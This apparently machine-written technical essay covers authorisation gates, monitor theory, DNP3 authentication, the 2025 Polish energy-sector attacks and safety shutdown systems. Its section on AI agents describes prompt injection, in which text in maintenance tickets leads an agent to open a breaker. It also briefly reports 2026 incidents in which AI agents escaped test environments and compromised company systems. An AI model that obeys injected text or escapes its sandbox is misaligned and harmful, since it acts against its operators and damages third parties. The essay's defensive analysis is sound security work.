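# Preventing unauthorised actions by automated systems in energy and finance, and adapting the methods to AI

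## Authorisation gates and what can be proved about them

An authorisation gate is a component that receives a proposed action and either releases it for execution or refuses it. Power grids, process plants, trading firms and banks use these gates because many of their actions are expensive and hard to reverse. Developers now build the same kind of check around AI systems that operate software on someone's behalf. Most of the theory comes from computer security, much of it from work in the 1970s on computers shared by many people. The theory is fairly exact about what a gate can guarantee.

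The opening of a circuit breaker shows where a gate can sit. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current in a high-voltage line, and opening it takes the line out of service. To disconnect a line for repairs, an operator in a control room selects its breaker on a screen. The control software turns the click into a message and sends it over a network to the substation, where a controller decodes it and energises a coil that releases the breaker's mechanism. Until the controller energises the coil, the command is only data, and a gate can still stop it. The gate could sit in the control-room software, at the substation's network entrance or in the controller itself. The later it sits, the fewer ways there are round it, because a gate in the control room cannot stop a message that an intruder injects beyond that point.

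Wherever the gate sits, somebody has to answer three questions before the breaker's coil gets its current. The first is who sent the request, and checking this is called authentication. If the request is forged, the other questions don't matter. The second is whether the sender may make the request at all, since a trainee can have a genuine login but no authority over transmission breakers. The third is whether the action is safe in the present state of the system. Suppose a parallel line is already out for maintenance. A senior operator could pass the first two checks, yet opening the breaker would push the load onto a third line that cannot carry it. Predicting such physical effects is a subject of its own. Each question needs its own answer, because a valid signature on a command does not show that the third line can carry the load.

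The gate is a function G(a, x, s) that takes an actor a, an action x with all its parameters, and the system state s, and returns either *release* or *refuse*. The state includes any relevant history, such as an approval someone gave ten minutes ago. In practice G uses the reported state, not the real one, so a broken sensor can make a correct rule produce a wrong decision. G must also return a decision when an input is missing or the software that evaluates the rules has crashed. A gate that returns *refuse* in these cases fails closed, whether the breaker itself is open or closed. Refusing can be dangerous, for example when the order was to cut the current to a burning transformer.

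### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, is the classic account of what makes a gate trustworthy. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences formed a barrier around the machine and its users, which could not stop someone with a legitimate account from writing programs to subvert the system from inside. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

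The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests to cover completely. Without complete coverage, nobody has grounds for believing that the monitor meets the first two requirements.

Anderson's example of a failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a kind of gate. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not apply every time. Treating the whole operating system as the gate does not solve the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and nobody could analyse it completely. It was also open to tampering, since a number of penetration exercises against GCOS III had already succeeded.

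Anderson thought testing could not establish that a system was secure. Hired attackers who break in reveal some of its flaws, but if they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether it is secure. At the time, no team known to the panel had failed. The study also acknowledges that a reference monitor depends on authentication, physical security and protected communications, so even a perfect one would not stop a thief with a stolen password.

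Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Four of them matter most for gates in energy and finance.

Complete mediation extends Anderson's "every time" requirement to the whole life of a system. The system must check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. Designers often store the result of a check to save time, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a stored approval becomes out of date when someone withdraws the permission.

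Least privilege gives each user and program only the permissions that the job needs. It limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse, but it does not prevent mistakes.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Businesses use a related rule called separation of duty, under which no actor can complete a sensitive action alone. The Clark-Wilson model formalised this rule for commercial data.

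A gate with fail-safe defaults refuses any action that no rule permits. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice, because a legitimate user who is refused for lack of a permission will complain, whereas if the gate allowed everything not prohibited, a missing prohibition would let a bad action through, quite possibly unnoticed. For the same reason, a gate that fails closed refuses an action when it cannot reach a decision.

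Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as guidelines rather than laws. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble that the designers should review and account for. They had good reason to be modest, because "no unauthorised action ever happens" is a negative requirement, and proving it requires anticipating every possible threat.

### Ways to write permissions

A gate needs a record of who may do what. The simplest form is the access matrix, a table with a row for each actor, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. This works for four operators and ten breakers but not for a bank with tens of thousands of staff, so administrators write the same information more compactly.

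Role-based access control grants permissions to roles and assigns actors to roles. When a shift engineer changes jobs, the administrator changes one assignment and leaves the permissions alone. The drawback is that everyone in a role has all of its permissions, at any hour and in any state of the grid.

Attribute rules determine whether to allow a request when it is made, using facts about the actor, the operation, the object and the circumstances. A rule might let a shift engineer open a breaker in her own region provided that the parallel line is in service. Software called a policy engine evaluates the written rules and decides each request. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor, describes two well-known policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Cedar refuses requests by default and has a formal model that lets people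 analyse a set of rules. Open Policy Agent keeps the rules separate from the application's code, so one set can govern many applications. Unlike roles, attribute rules can take account of the present state, but they are only as good as the data behind the attributes.

Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the system takes as incontestable proof that whoever presents it may access the object it names. The gate therefore does not have to look up who is presenting it. However, a holder may be able to pass the ticket on, and the issuer may struggle to revoke it, so designers often limit what a ticket covers and give it an expiry time.

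### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Even if the engineers get all of this right, there is a limit to what the gate can guarantee. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out that limit for every mechanism that watches a system step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy.

Call a sequence of steps an execution, and let ok(σ) be the monitor's verdict on an execution σ. The monitor has nothing to go on except the steps up to now, and from this Schneider derives three conditions on any policy that it can enforce:

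- A system satisfies the policy exactly when ok(σ) holds for each of its executions σ taken alone. The monitor cannot compare what happened with other runs that might have happened.
- If ok(τ) fails for a finite execution τ, then ok(τσ) fails for every continuation σ. Later good behaviour cannot redeem a bad beginning, because the system might stop before the good part arrives.
- If ok(σ) fails, then it already fails for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

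A policy that meets all three is a safety property, meaning it requires that something bad never happens, so any violation is visible in a finite record of events. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

The rule "Nobody opens this breaker while the parallel line is out" is a safety property, because a finite record can show that someone broke it. No finite record can show a violation of "Every approved repair eventually takes place", since a repair that is still waiting might happen later, so that rule is not a safety property. Rules about information flow are not safety properties either. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been had the secret been different, and a single run cannot show that. Designers who want to control information flow with a monitor therefore have to enforce a stricter rule that implies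 the one they want.

Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor, which matters for anyone who runs physical equipment. For example, the rule that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation shows up in a finite record. But a monitor enforces rules by stopping actions, and it cannot stop time from passing. Power grids have the same kind of requirement, since protection equipment must disconnect a fault within a fraction of a second. A gate can block a wrong opening of a breaker, but it cannot make a breaker open by refusing other actions.

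Schneider writes policies as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a rule for moving between states. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the system and feeds it each step just before the step happens. If the automaton has no move for that step, the monitor stops the system. Here is a small one for "no payment before approval", which starts in the state *waiting*:

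| Present state | Next step is *approve* | Next step is *pay* | Next step is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *waiting* | go to *approved* | no move: refuse | stay |
| *approved* | stay | go to *waiting* | stay |

Given the sequence log in, approve, pay, pay, the automaton stays in *waiting* at the login, moves to *approved* at the approval, and returns to *waiting* at the first payment. It has no transition for the second payment because the first used up the approval. If the automaton stayed in *approved* after a payment, a single approval would cover any number of payments. That version would also satisfy the rule "no payment before approval", so a rule meant to require a new approval for each payment has to say so explicitly.

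The table has a worse gap, because nothing in it ties the approval to the payment. A manager can approve $100 to a supplier and a clerk can then send $1 million to a stranger. To fix this, the state can be a set A of approved payments, empty at the start, where each payment p consists of a payee, an amount and a unique reference. The step approve(p) adds p to A. The monitor allows pay(p) only if p is in A, and then removes p from A. If someone alters one digit of the account number after the approval, the altered payment is not in A, so the monitor blocks it. The automaton also enforces separation of duty if we add the condition that different people must approve and pay p.

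No version of the automaton can make the bank pay. Schneider notes the same limit in his example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

Monitors in series enforce all of their policies together, so a bank can add a sanctions check to an approval check without rebuilding either. A monitor that is stricter than the policy also enforces it, but may block good actions. For example, a monitor that forbids everything is provably secure but useless. Even with a proof that a gate never releases a bad action, an evaluation still has to measure how many good actions the gate refuses.

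The theorem assumes several things that engineers have to make true. The monitor must be able to stop the system, and the system must not be able to write to the monitor's memory. Every relevant step must reach the monitor (complete mediation again). The names in the policy must also match events in the world. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages. A system may have many ways to send one, some of them deep inside it, and the definition of "send" has to cover them all. Similarly, if a bank can move money by wire, card refund and manual correction of the ledger, the definition of "pay" has to include all three. An automaton that monitors only wires gives no guarantee about refunds or ledger corrections.

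Most gates in practice refuse a single command and let the actor continue, whereas Schneider's monitor stops the actor. He shows that adding the option to refuse single commands does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that can also insert its own steps can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, but inserting steps goes beyond gating.

### Whether a right can leak

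The payment automaton has fixed rules, but most permission systems let people change the rules while the system runs, by creating accounts, sharing files and delegating authority. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file in such a system, one must check whether he may read it now, whether he may change the file's permissions, whether he may change who may change them, and so on.

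*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a protection system as an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it performs a series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys an actor or an object. A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not hold it before. The paper proves that whether any sequence of commands can leak a particular right from a given starting matrix is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every system.

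The proof uses the matrix of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each actor in the matrix represents one cell on the machine's tape. The rights an actor holds over itself record the symbol in that cell and, at one cell, the machine's state. Each command simulates one of the machine's moves. The right in question leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary machine will.

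Harrison and colleagues point out that people can still prove particular systems safe. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a small example with a short proof. A user named Alice owns a file. Commands let users create files, transfer ownership and grant the right to read, but a user must already hold the right to read in order to grant it. Nobody holds it at the start, so nobody can ever grant it, and the right to read is safe.

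The undecidability result also does not apply to some whole classes of system. The Turing machine needs an unlimited supply of new actors to serve as tape. If no command can create anything, the matrix has finitely many possible contents, and a program could in principle search them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this search is probably too slow for large cases. The question is also decidable when each command performs a single operation, though Harrison and colleagues conceded that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found that part of the original proof for this case wrongly ignored the effect of deleting rights. They repaired the proof, and the main undecidability result stands. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder also in 1976, for which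 the question can be settled in time proportional to the size of the system.

In practice, an industrial gate's permission table should be out of reach of the actors it governs. If no command available during normal operation can add a right to the table, no right can leak during that time. The hard question is then whether rights can leak through the few people who maintain the table, and an auditor may be able to answer that.

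### When the actor is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given parameters, such as `open_breaker` with the breaker's number. Schneider's theorem does not depend on how the monitored system picks its steps, so it applies to an agent as it does to any other program. However, the case for trusting the actor is weaker when the actor is an AI agent.

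Engineers can usually design a conventional control program to issue the same command whenever it receives the same inputs, and they can rely on this when testing it. A language model commonly samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request may produce different tool calls on different runs. A hundred correct runs therefore help estimate how often the agent errs, but they cannot prove that the next run will be correct.

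The agent is also open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in data the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an agent that reads maintenance tickets before planning an outage might open a second breaker because a line in one ticket told it to. The tool call carries the agent's own credentials and falls within its permissions, so the checks on identity and authority both pass, although no one with authority wanted the action. This is close to Anderson's malicious user, an insider with a valid account, except that the agent may start acting against its operator's wishes in the middle of a task because of something it read.

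Systems that use an AI agent must therefore rely more on least privilege than those that use a trained operator. If the agent has no permission to open the second breaker, the gate will block that command regardless of what a ticket says. But the agent may be able to bypass the gate. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, describes the incidents of 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and compromised the systems of several companies.

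An agent also goes through more steps between request and action. Wu and colleagues describe how it interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, turns the plan into tool calls and finally fills in the amount, the recipient or the device setting. The finished action may differ materially from what the person asked for, and the evidence or policy behind an approval may have changed in the meantime. So approval of the plan should not count as approval of the call. The gate has to check the finished call with every parameter in place, for the same reason that the payment automaton had to store p and not merely the fact that somebody had approved something. Wu and colleagues propose a gate of this kind, but they say it does not establish that the request reflects what the human meant, that the evidence is true or that the gate cannot be bypassed.

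How well a gate can check an agent's requests depends heavily on which tools the agent has. Anderson thought that the computers of 1972 could support a reasonably secure service if its builders were trustworthy and users could only submit queries to a database, but not if users could write programs. The same distinction applies to agents. A gate can check a request to open breaker 12 against a rule. If the agent asks to run a 200-line script, the gate would have to work out what the script will do, and predicting the behaviour of an arbitrary program is another problem that no algorithm solves in general.

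## Authenticating remote commands to substations and wind farms

A rule about who may open breaker 12 is useless unless the substation can verify who sent the command. For decades most substations could not do this, and many still cannot.

A utility's control centre runs a master station, a computer that collects readings from remote sites and sends them commands. At each site, an outstation receives the messages and operates the equipment. Both ends must use the same message format. One such format is DNP3, the Distributed Network Protocol, which EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, described in 2014 as the most widely used utility protocol in North America. The messages may travel over serial cables, Ethernet, Wi-Fi or unencrypted radio.

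A basic DNP3 command contains the addresses of the sender and the receiver, a code for the type of request, the number of the output to operate, and a checksum. The checksum catches bits that noise has flipped on the line. It does not show who sent the message, because anyone can compute it, and the sender's address doesn't either, because anyone can enter a false one. So an outstation with no further protection carries out any well-formed command that reaches it. This was tolerable when the line was the utility's own cable and an intruder had to dig it up, but much less so once utilities moved the traffic to radio and shared networks.

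### Select before operate

Basic DNP3 does offer one check before a breaker moves, called select-before-operate. The master first sends a *select* message that names the output and the operation, for example "breaker 12, open". The outstation checks that it has that output and can perform the operation. It then reserves the output, starts a short timer and repeats the request to the master. If the reply matches the request, the master sends an *operate* message with the same contents. The outstation acts only if this message matches the selection, comes next in the sequence and arrives before the timer runs out.

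This protects well against accidents. If a fault changes "breaker 12" to "breaker 13" in transit, the reply lists breaker 13 and the master stops. A stray *operate* message does nothing, because no selection matches it.

However, the same sender supplies both messages, so an intruder who can send the first can also send the second. The outstation will then complete the procedure as it would with the control centre. Select-before-operate therefore does not provide separation of duty, which requires two actors. DNP3 also has a *direct operate* command that skips the selection.

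### Challenge and response

Secure Authentication version 5, which became part of the DNP3 standard in 2012, adds the missing evidence of who sent a command. The draft *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) addresses only four threats: posing as an authorised user, modifying a message, replaying an old message, and eavesdropping on the exchange of keys. Anyone with access to the line can still read the commands.

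The master and the outstation share a secret session key K. Suppose the master sends the command m, "open breaker 12". The outstation treats it as critical and does not act on it yet.

1. The outstation adds one to a counter n, picks a fresh random number r, and sends back the challenge c = (n, u, r), where u is the user's number.
2. The master computes t = HMAC_K(c, m) and returns t along with n and u.
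3. The outstation computes the same quantity from its own copies of K, c and m. If the result equals t, it opens the breaker. If not, it drops the command.

HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output. The formula is HMAC_K(x) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ x)), where K is the secret key, x is the message, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. Nobody should be able to compute the correct code for a new message without K.

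The code is computed from the command, so if an attacker changes 12 to 13 in transit, the code no longer matches. It is also computed from r, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of today's exchange tomorrow, when the outstation will pick a different r. The payment automaton provided the same two protections by storing the exact payment and using up the approval, and single-use approvals for AI actions also depend on them.

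To avoid sending extra messages for every command over a slow radio link, the master may switch to "aggressive mode" after one full exchange and send the next command m′ together with its code. It reuses the last challenge c and raises the counter n by one, so the code is roughly HMAC_K("aggressive", n+1, c, m′). Because the challenge is not new, protection against replayed commands now depends on the counter.

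All this assumes that both ends already have K and nobody else does. Version 5 gets there with three layers of keys.

| Key | Use | How the outstation gets it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session keys, one for each direction | Codes on commands and readings | From the master, under the update key | About 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, both adjustable |
| Update key | Encrypting new session keys | The first by hand, for example on a USB stick; later ones from a central authority by way of the master | Longer |
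| Authority key, or public and private key pairs | Protecting new update keys | By hand or another secure channel | Long-term |

The layers limit the damage from a stolen session key. The thief can forge commands until the key expires, but cannot work out the next one, because the master generates each session key afresh. The key exchange has its own protection against replay. The outstation sends a status message containing a new random number, and the master must encrypt a copy of that message together with the new keys. If the copy does not match, the outstation rejects the keys.

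### What the Oxford analysis proved

Each of these exchanges is simple on its own, but they share keys and counters and can follow one another in almost any order, so an attacker might use a message from one exchange to attack another. *Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017) presented the first formal analysis of the exchanges in combination. The extended version (2018) extended the analysis to the optional mode that distributes update keys with public-key cryptography.

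They used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. The user describes the protocol as rules, each listing what must be true before a step, what becomes true after it, and what to write in a log. A security property is a statement about every possible log. Tamarin starts from a violation of the property and works backwards, searching for a sequence of steps that could have led to it. If every path backwards ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of sessions, which testing could not establish.

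The extended model has 36 rules. The attacker in it controls the whole network, and can read, block, alter or invent any message. The attacker can also steal keys, though not the ones that protect the message in question. Against this attacker Cremers and colleagues proved three properties:

- **Agreement.** If an outstation or a master accepts a critical message, then a party with the same initial update key sent exactly that message, in the same mode and the same direction.
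- **No replay.** Each accepted message also corresponds to a different sent message, so nobody can get one command accepted twice.
- **Secrecy of keys.** The attacker does not learn the update keys or session keys, except by stealing them or the keys that protected them in transit.

The agreement property is relatively weak. It refers to "a party with the same initial update key" rather than a specific device, because the protocol does not give every device a clear identity. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the property is the best they could hope to prove.

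Most steps begin and end in the same idle state, so a naive backward search loops. To get Tamarin to finish, the researchers first had to prove facts about what stays constant from step to step, for example that session keys change only in one particular exchange. Adding a single optional feature, the public-key mode, then raised the processor time from about 7 minutes to 31. That is still short, but the researchers also had to revise almost every intermediate result by hand.

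The proof contradicted a 2016 finding by Amoah, Çamtepe and Foo, who had reported a replay attack on the protocol. In their scenario, the attacker intercepts a challenge and raises its counter by one before passing it on. The outstation then rejects the master's reply because its counter is wrong for an ordinary reply. But the raised counter is correct for aggressive mode, so the attacker repackages the reply as an aggressive-mode command.

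This attack does not work, because the standard requires the code on an aggressive-mode command to cover the headers that mark the command as aggressive-mode. The master computed its code for an ordinary reply, without those headers, and the attacker cannot compute a new code without K. Cremers and colleagues could reproduce the attack only by removing the mode from both codes and deleting a check on the counter. They wrote to the three researchers, and Amoah and Foo confirmed that they had modelled the code incorrectly and that the attack would not be possible.

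Because its model left out a header, one formal analysis found an attack that does not exist. A model that is stricter than the real devices has the opposite problem and will miss attacks that do exist. This matters here because the standard specifies when a sender should increase the counter, but not which values a receiver should accept. Cremers and colleagues assumed that receivers accept only increasing values. A device that accepts other values could be vulnerable to replayed aggressive-mode commands and still comply with the standard.

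The standard also does not define what a receiver does when the counter passes 4,294,967,295 and returns to zero, which would take about 136 years at one message a second. The model leaves this case out. A lost challenge is a more practical problem. If the outstation sends a new challenge that never arrives, a legitimate master may still use the previous one, and the standard does not always specify whether the outstation should accept it.

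Most of the researchers' recommendations follow from these gaps. They want the standard to specify which counter values are valid, how long devices keep old challenges, and how a receiver computes the code it compares. They also want the message that delivers a new update key in the default mode to name the intended outstation. Otherwise, an attacker who already has the new key could get one outstation to accept a key meant for another. They consider this attack minor because it requires a stolen key and two outstations that are changing keys with the same user at the same time.

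Two further recommendations, to use public-key methods more widely and to retire the ageing hash function SHA-1, come from general good practice. Tamarin could not have found a weakness in SHA-1, because this kind of analysis treats all cryptography as perfect. An attacker in the model either has a whole key or knows nothing about it.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the design, not programming errors in an outstation. It also does not cover theft of the keys that protect the current session. According to the standard, if a device stores its update keys insecurely, "the entire authentication mechanism is compromised". The proof does not guarantee that commands arrive, either. An attacker can block every message without violating any of the three properties, and version 5 has no defence against this.

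The standard's largest omission is authorisation. The 2011 draft refers to a user "authorized to access the services of the outstation", but Cremers and colleagues observe that the standard has no explicit concept of authorisation. The outstation checks that a command came from a holder of the right key. This does not stop a tired operator from opening the wrong breaker, or an intruder from sending commands from the operator's desk, because both have the right key. Plants rely on other protections against such commands, including independent shutdown systems that act on physical measurements regardless of who sent the command.

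DNP3's designers tried to let an outstation tell apart several users of one master and give them different roles, by having the master hold a separate key for each user. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019) explains why this failed. The master had to know every user's key to open a session, so it could impersonate any of them without their knowledge, and the outstation was authenticating only the master. The committee in charge decided to declare the feature obsolete in version 5 and drop it from version 6.

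Roles do exist elsewhere in grid standards. IEC 62351, an international series on the security of power-system communications, contains the specification on which DNP3's authentication is based and a separate part on role-based access control. That part defines standard roles, such as viewer, operator, engineer and security administrator, and ways for a person to present a signed credential stating their role. A viewer, for example, may read values but not operate a breaker. The complete series, IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2026), has 2,368 pages.

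A device can apply a person's role only if it can identify who sent the command. If the outstation authenticates only the master, the control centre has to check the person, and anyone who takes over the master can bypass that check. Checking roles at the substation better protects against this, but it requires credentials for each person at each device, and somebody has to issue and revoke them.

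### Version 6 and the slow spread of authentication

The successor, version 6, is still in development. In May 2026 DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* listed it among recent and current developments, next to an Authorization Management Protocol and an update of the DNP3 standard. A copy of the group's page from January has a "DNP3 Security Layer" in the same position, apparently a new name for the same work. By late 2024 IEEE, which publishes the standard, had made the 2012 edition inactive, as it does with standards that nobody has revised within ten years. In May 2026 its page for the 2010 edition still showed the revision as a draft project. A utility that wants authenticated DNP3 today is therefore mostly choosing a design from 2012.

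In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide subtitled "Why Johnny Can't Authenticate". MeriTalk reported that CISA found many operators still using protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, although secure versions have existed for over two decades. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the findings come from interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. Such interviews can help explain why operators haven't adopted the secure versions, but they don't show what percentage of substations lack authentication.

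Key management seems to be a bigger obstacle than incompatible equipment. At an EPRI event in 2014, several manufacturers showed that their authenticated devices worked together. But *Progress in DNP3 security* (2015) reports that work on a key management protocol had only just begun, three years after version 5 became a standard. Version 5 also does not cover the link between the master and the central authority. A utility with a thousand outstations therefore had to deliver a thousand initial keys by hand and find its own way to manage the rest, and a mistake could leave it unable to operate its own breakers.

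Some utilities protect the connection instead of the individual message. *All About Eve* (Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron, 2019), a paper from a utility and an equipment manufacturer, compares DNP3's authentication with TLS and IPsec, two general methods for securing network links. A secure link protects messages only between its two ends. If it ends at a router outside the outstation, an intruder on the cable between them can still inject commands. DNP3's authentication code stays with the command past the router, until the outstation checks it.

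### The attacks of 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. It was the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams. In January 2026 CERT Polska described most of the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, and in August it described the attack on the smaller heat and power plant.

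At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each farm to the grid. The regional grid operator monitors and controls these substations remotely, normally with nobody on site. Nearly every device there lacked some basic check on who was logging in.

| Equipment | Missing check | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall and remote-access gateway | No second login factor, on a login page open to the internet | Factory reset, with loss of logs |
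| Hitachi outstations | Default password; no active signature check on new firmware | Corrupted firmware and endless restarts |
| Mikronika outstations | Default password on an account with full rights | Deletion of the system's files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default password on an account that the recommended set-up disables | Deletion of essential files; relays would not restart |
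| Operator computers, at some sites | Default password from installation | Destruction of files |
| Moxa serial converters | Default password | Reset to an unreachable address |

With the outstations ruined, the grid operator could no longer monitor or control the farms, though they kept generating. CERT Polska notes that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

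At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers used accounts without a second login factor and tried to erase the computers. Security software detected files changing and stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines where it had already begun.

At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers switched the industrial controllers to stop mode, which shut down a steam turbine and the treatment of process water. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers kept heat and electricity. Staff at first attributed the stoppage to a mistake by contractors who were doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska took more than three months to establish what had happened (*Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*).

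The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm. The grid operator communicated with its remote sites over a private mobile network, on which any device could connect to any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that had a default password. The operator required traffic between its control system and an outstation to pass over a serial link, in this case using DNP3. The wind farm complied, but nobody had set a requirement for the administrative login of the mobile router, which was also connected to the farm's ordinary network.

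This is a failure of complete mediation, because the operator had restricted the path for commands but the maintenance path bypassed that restriction. CERT Polska found that the same open configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends that operators block connections between devices on such networks, and that plants treat the networks as untrusted, or as equivalent to the internet if the plants have no control over them.

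### What message authentication would have changed

Version 5 would have prevented almost none of this damage. The attackers logged in to the devices through administrative services, which DNP3's authentication does not cover, so they did not need to forge a DNP3 command. Even a perfect check on the command "open breaker 12" does not help if an attacker can replace the software that performs the check. Authentication also cannot restore contact with an outstation that no longer starts.

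Authentication would have mattered if the attackers had tried to switch breakers by sending false commands over the DNP3 link. A correct implementation would have refused commands from anyone without the session key. Even then, it would have given these sites little protection, because an attacker with full rights on an outstation may be able to read its keys or operate its outputs directly.

The attack on the smaller heat plant is the best case for authenticated commands, though it used Siemens's S7 protocol rather than DNP3. The attackers connected to the controllers, which then stopped. If the controllers had required proof of identity before accepting a change of state, they would probably have rejected it. The logs are gone, so this is an inference.

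ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports that after the attacks CISA again warned operators about protocols without authentication. The warning is sound, but most of the damage in Poland resulted from a different weakness, default passwords. A utility that had adopted authenticated DNP3 but kept its default passwords would have fared about as badly as these wind farms did.

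Some direct evidence supports simpler checks. The attackers failed to break into an operator computer that had a different administrator password, and left it undamaged. They also failed twice to log in to the smaller heat plant's firewall. A signature check on new firmware would have been less certain to help, because some of the outstations were too old to have one, and a known flaw let attackers bypass the check until Hitachi fixed this in a later version. However, the attackers got into the wind farm's mobile router even though its installer had changed the default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how.

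## Safety shutdown systems and the 2017 Triton attack

Refineries and chemical plants have safety shutdown systems with their own sensors for pressure, temperature or flow. When a reading crosses a limit, the system shuts the equipment down, whatever the cause. It does not depend on commands, so it still works when an authorised person with valid credentials issues a dangerous one.

The simplest version is an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless a physical condition holds. On a gas-fired furnace, an interlock can keep the fuel valve shut until a fan has blown out any leftover gas, which could explode when the burner lights. In the notation G(a, x, s), an interlock's decision depends on the action x and the state s but not on the actor a.

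A safety instrumented system can also act when nobody has issued a command. It consists of sensors, logic and actuators that are separate from the ones that run the plant. Suppose the control system holds a vessel at 10 bar by adjusting a feed valve. The safety system has a second pressure sensor, its own controller and a second valve on the same pipe. If its sensor reads 14 bar, it closes its valve, even if the operator is trying to feed in more material. A gate that can only refuse commands couldn't stop a pressure rise that no command caused.

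### Why a plant can usually stop

A safety system needs a safe state to bring the plant to, which is a condition in which the plant can remain without harming anyone. Process plants usually have one, because most of the danger comes from the fuel and material that the plant keeps feeding in. If the system stops the feed and fuel and releases excess pressure to a flare, the contents generally cool down.

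Designers often use electric current or compressed air to hold a shutdown valve open against a spring. If a wire breaks or the controller stops working, the spring closes the valve, so it fails closed without needing any software to act.

Some reactions generate their own heat and need cooling for hours after the feed stops, so switching everything off is not always safe. A safe state is even harder to find for a power grid, because disconnecting equipment can itself cause damage. Even when a plant can be shut down safely, a false alarm can halt production for days. Designers therefore want a system that shuts the plant down when it should and rarely otherwise.

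### The arithmetic of failure on demand

Two international standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industry. Both rate a shutdown function by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed.

The main worry is a hidden fault. A shutdown valve may rust in the open position, and nobody notices because it is normally open anyway. Staff find such faults by testing the valve at regular intervals. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous faults per hour and T the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that a fault has appeared is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The need for a shutdown can arise at any time between tests, so the average is

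(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (about one fault in 57 years) and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), this gives 0.0088. The standards sort such figures into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A single channel of this quality just reaches level 2. If the plant needs the shutdown once in ten years, the shutdown will fail it about once in 1,100 years. (The standards also set requirements for redundancy and for the way engineers develop the system, so a low number is not enough to earn a level.)

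To do better, engineers install three channels and shut down the plant when any two signal a shutdown. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* shows why this arrangement survives one fault of either kind. If one channel gives a permanent false alarm, the plant keeps running until either of the other two also signals a shutdown. If one channel is dead, the other two can still stop the plant together. The system fails dangerously only when at least two channels are dead. Each of the three possible pairs is dead at time t with a probability of about (λt)², and the average of 3(λt)² between tests is (λT)², or 0.0003.

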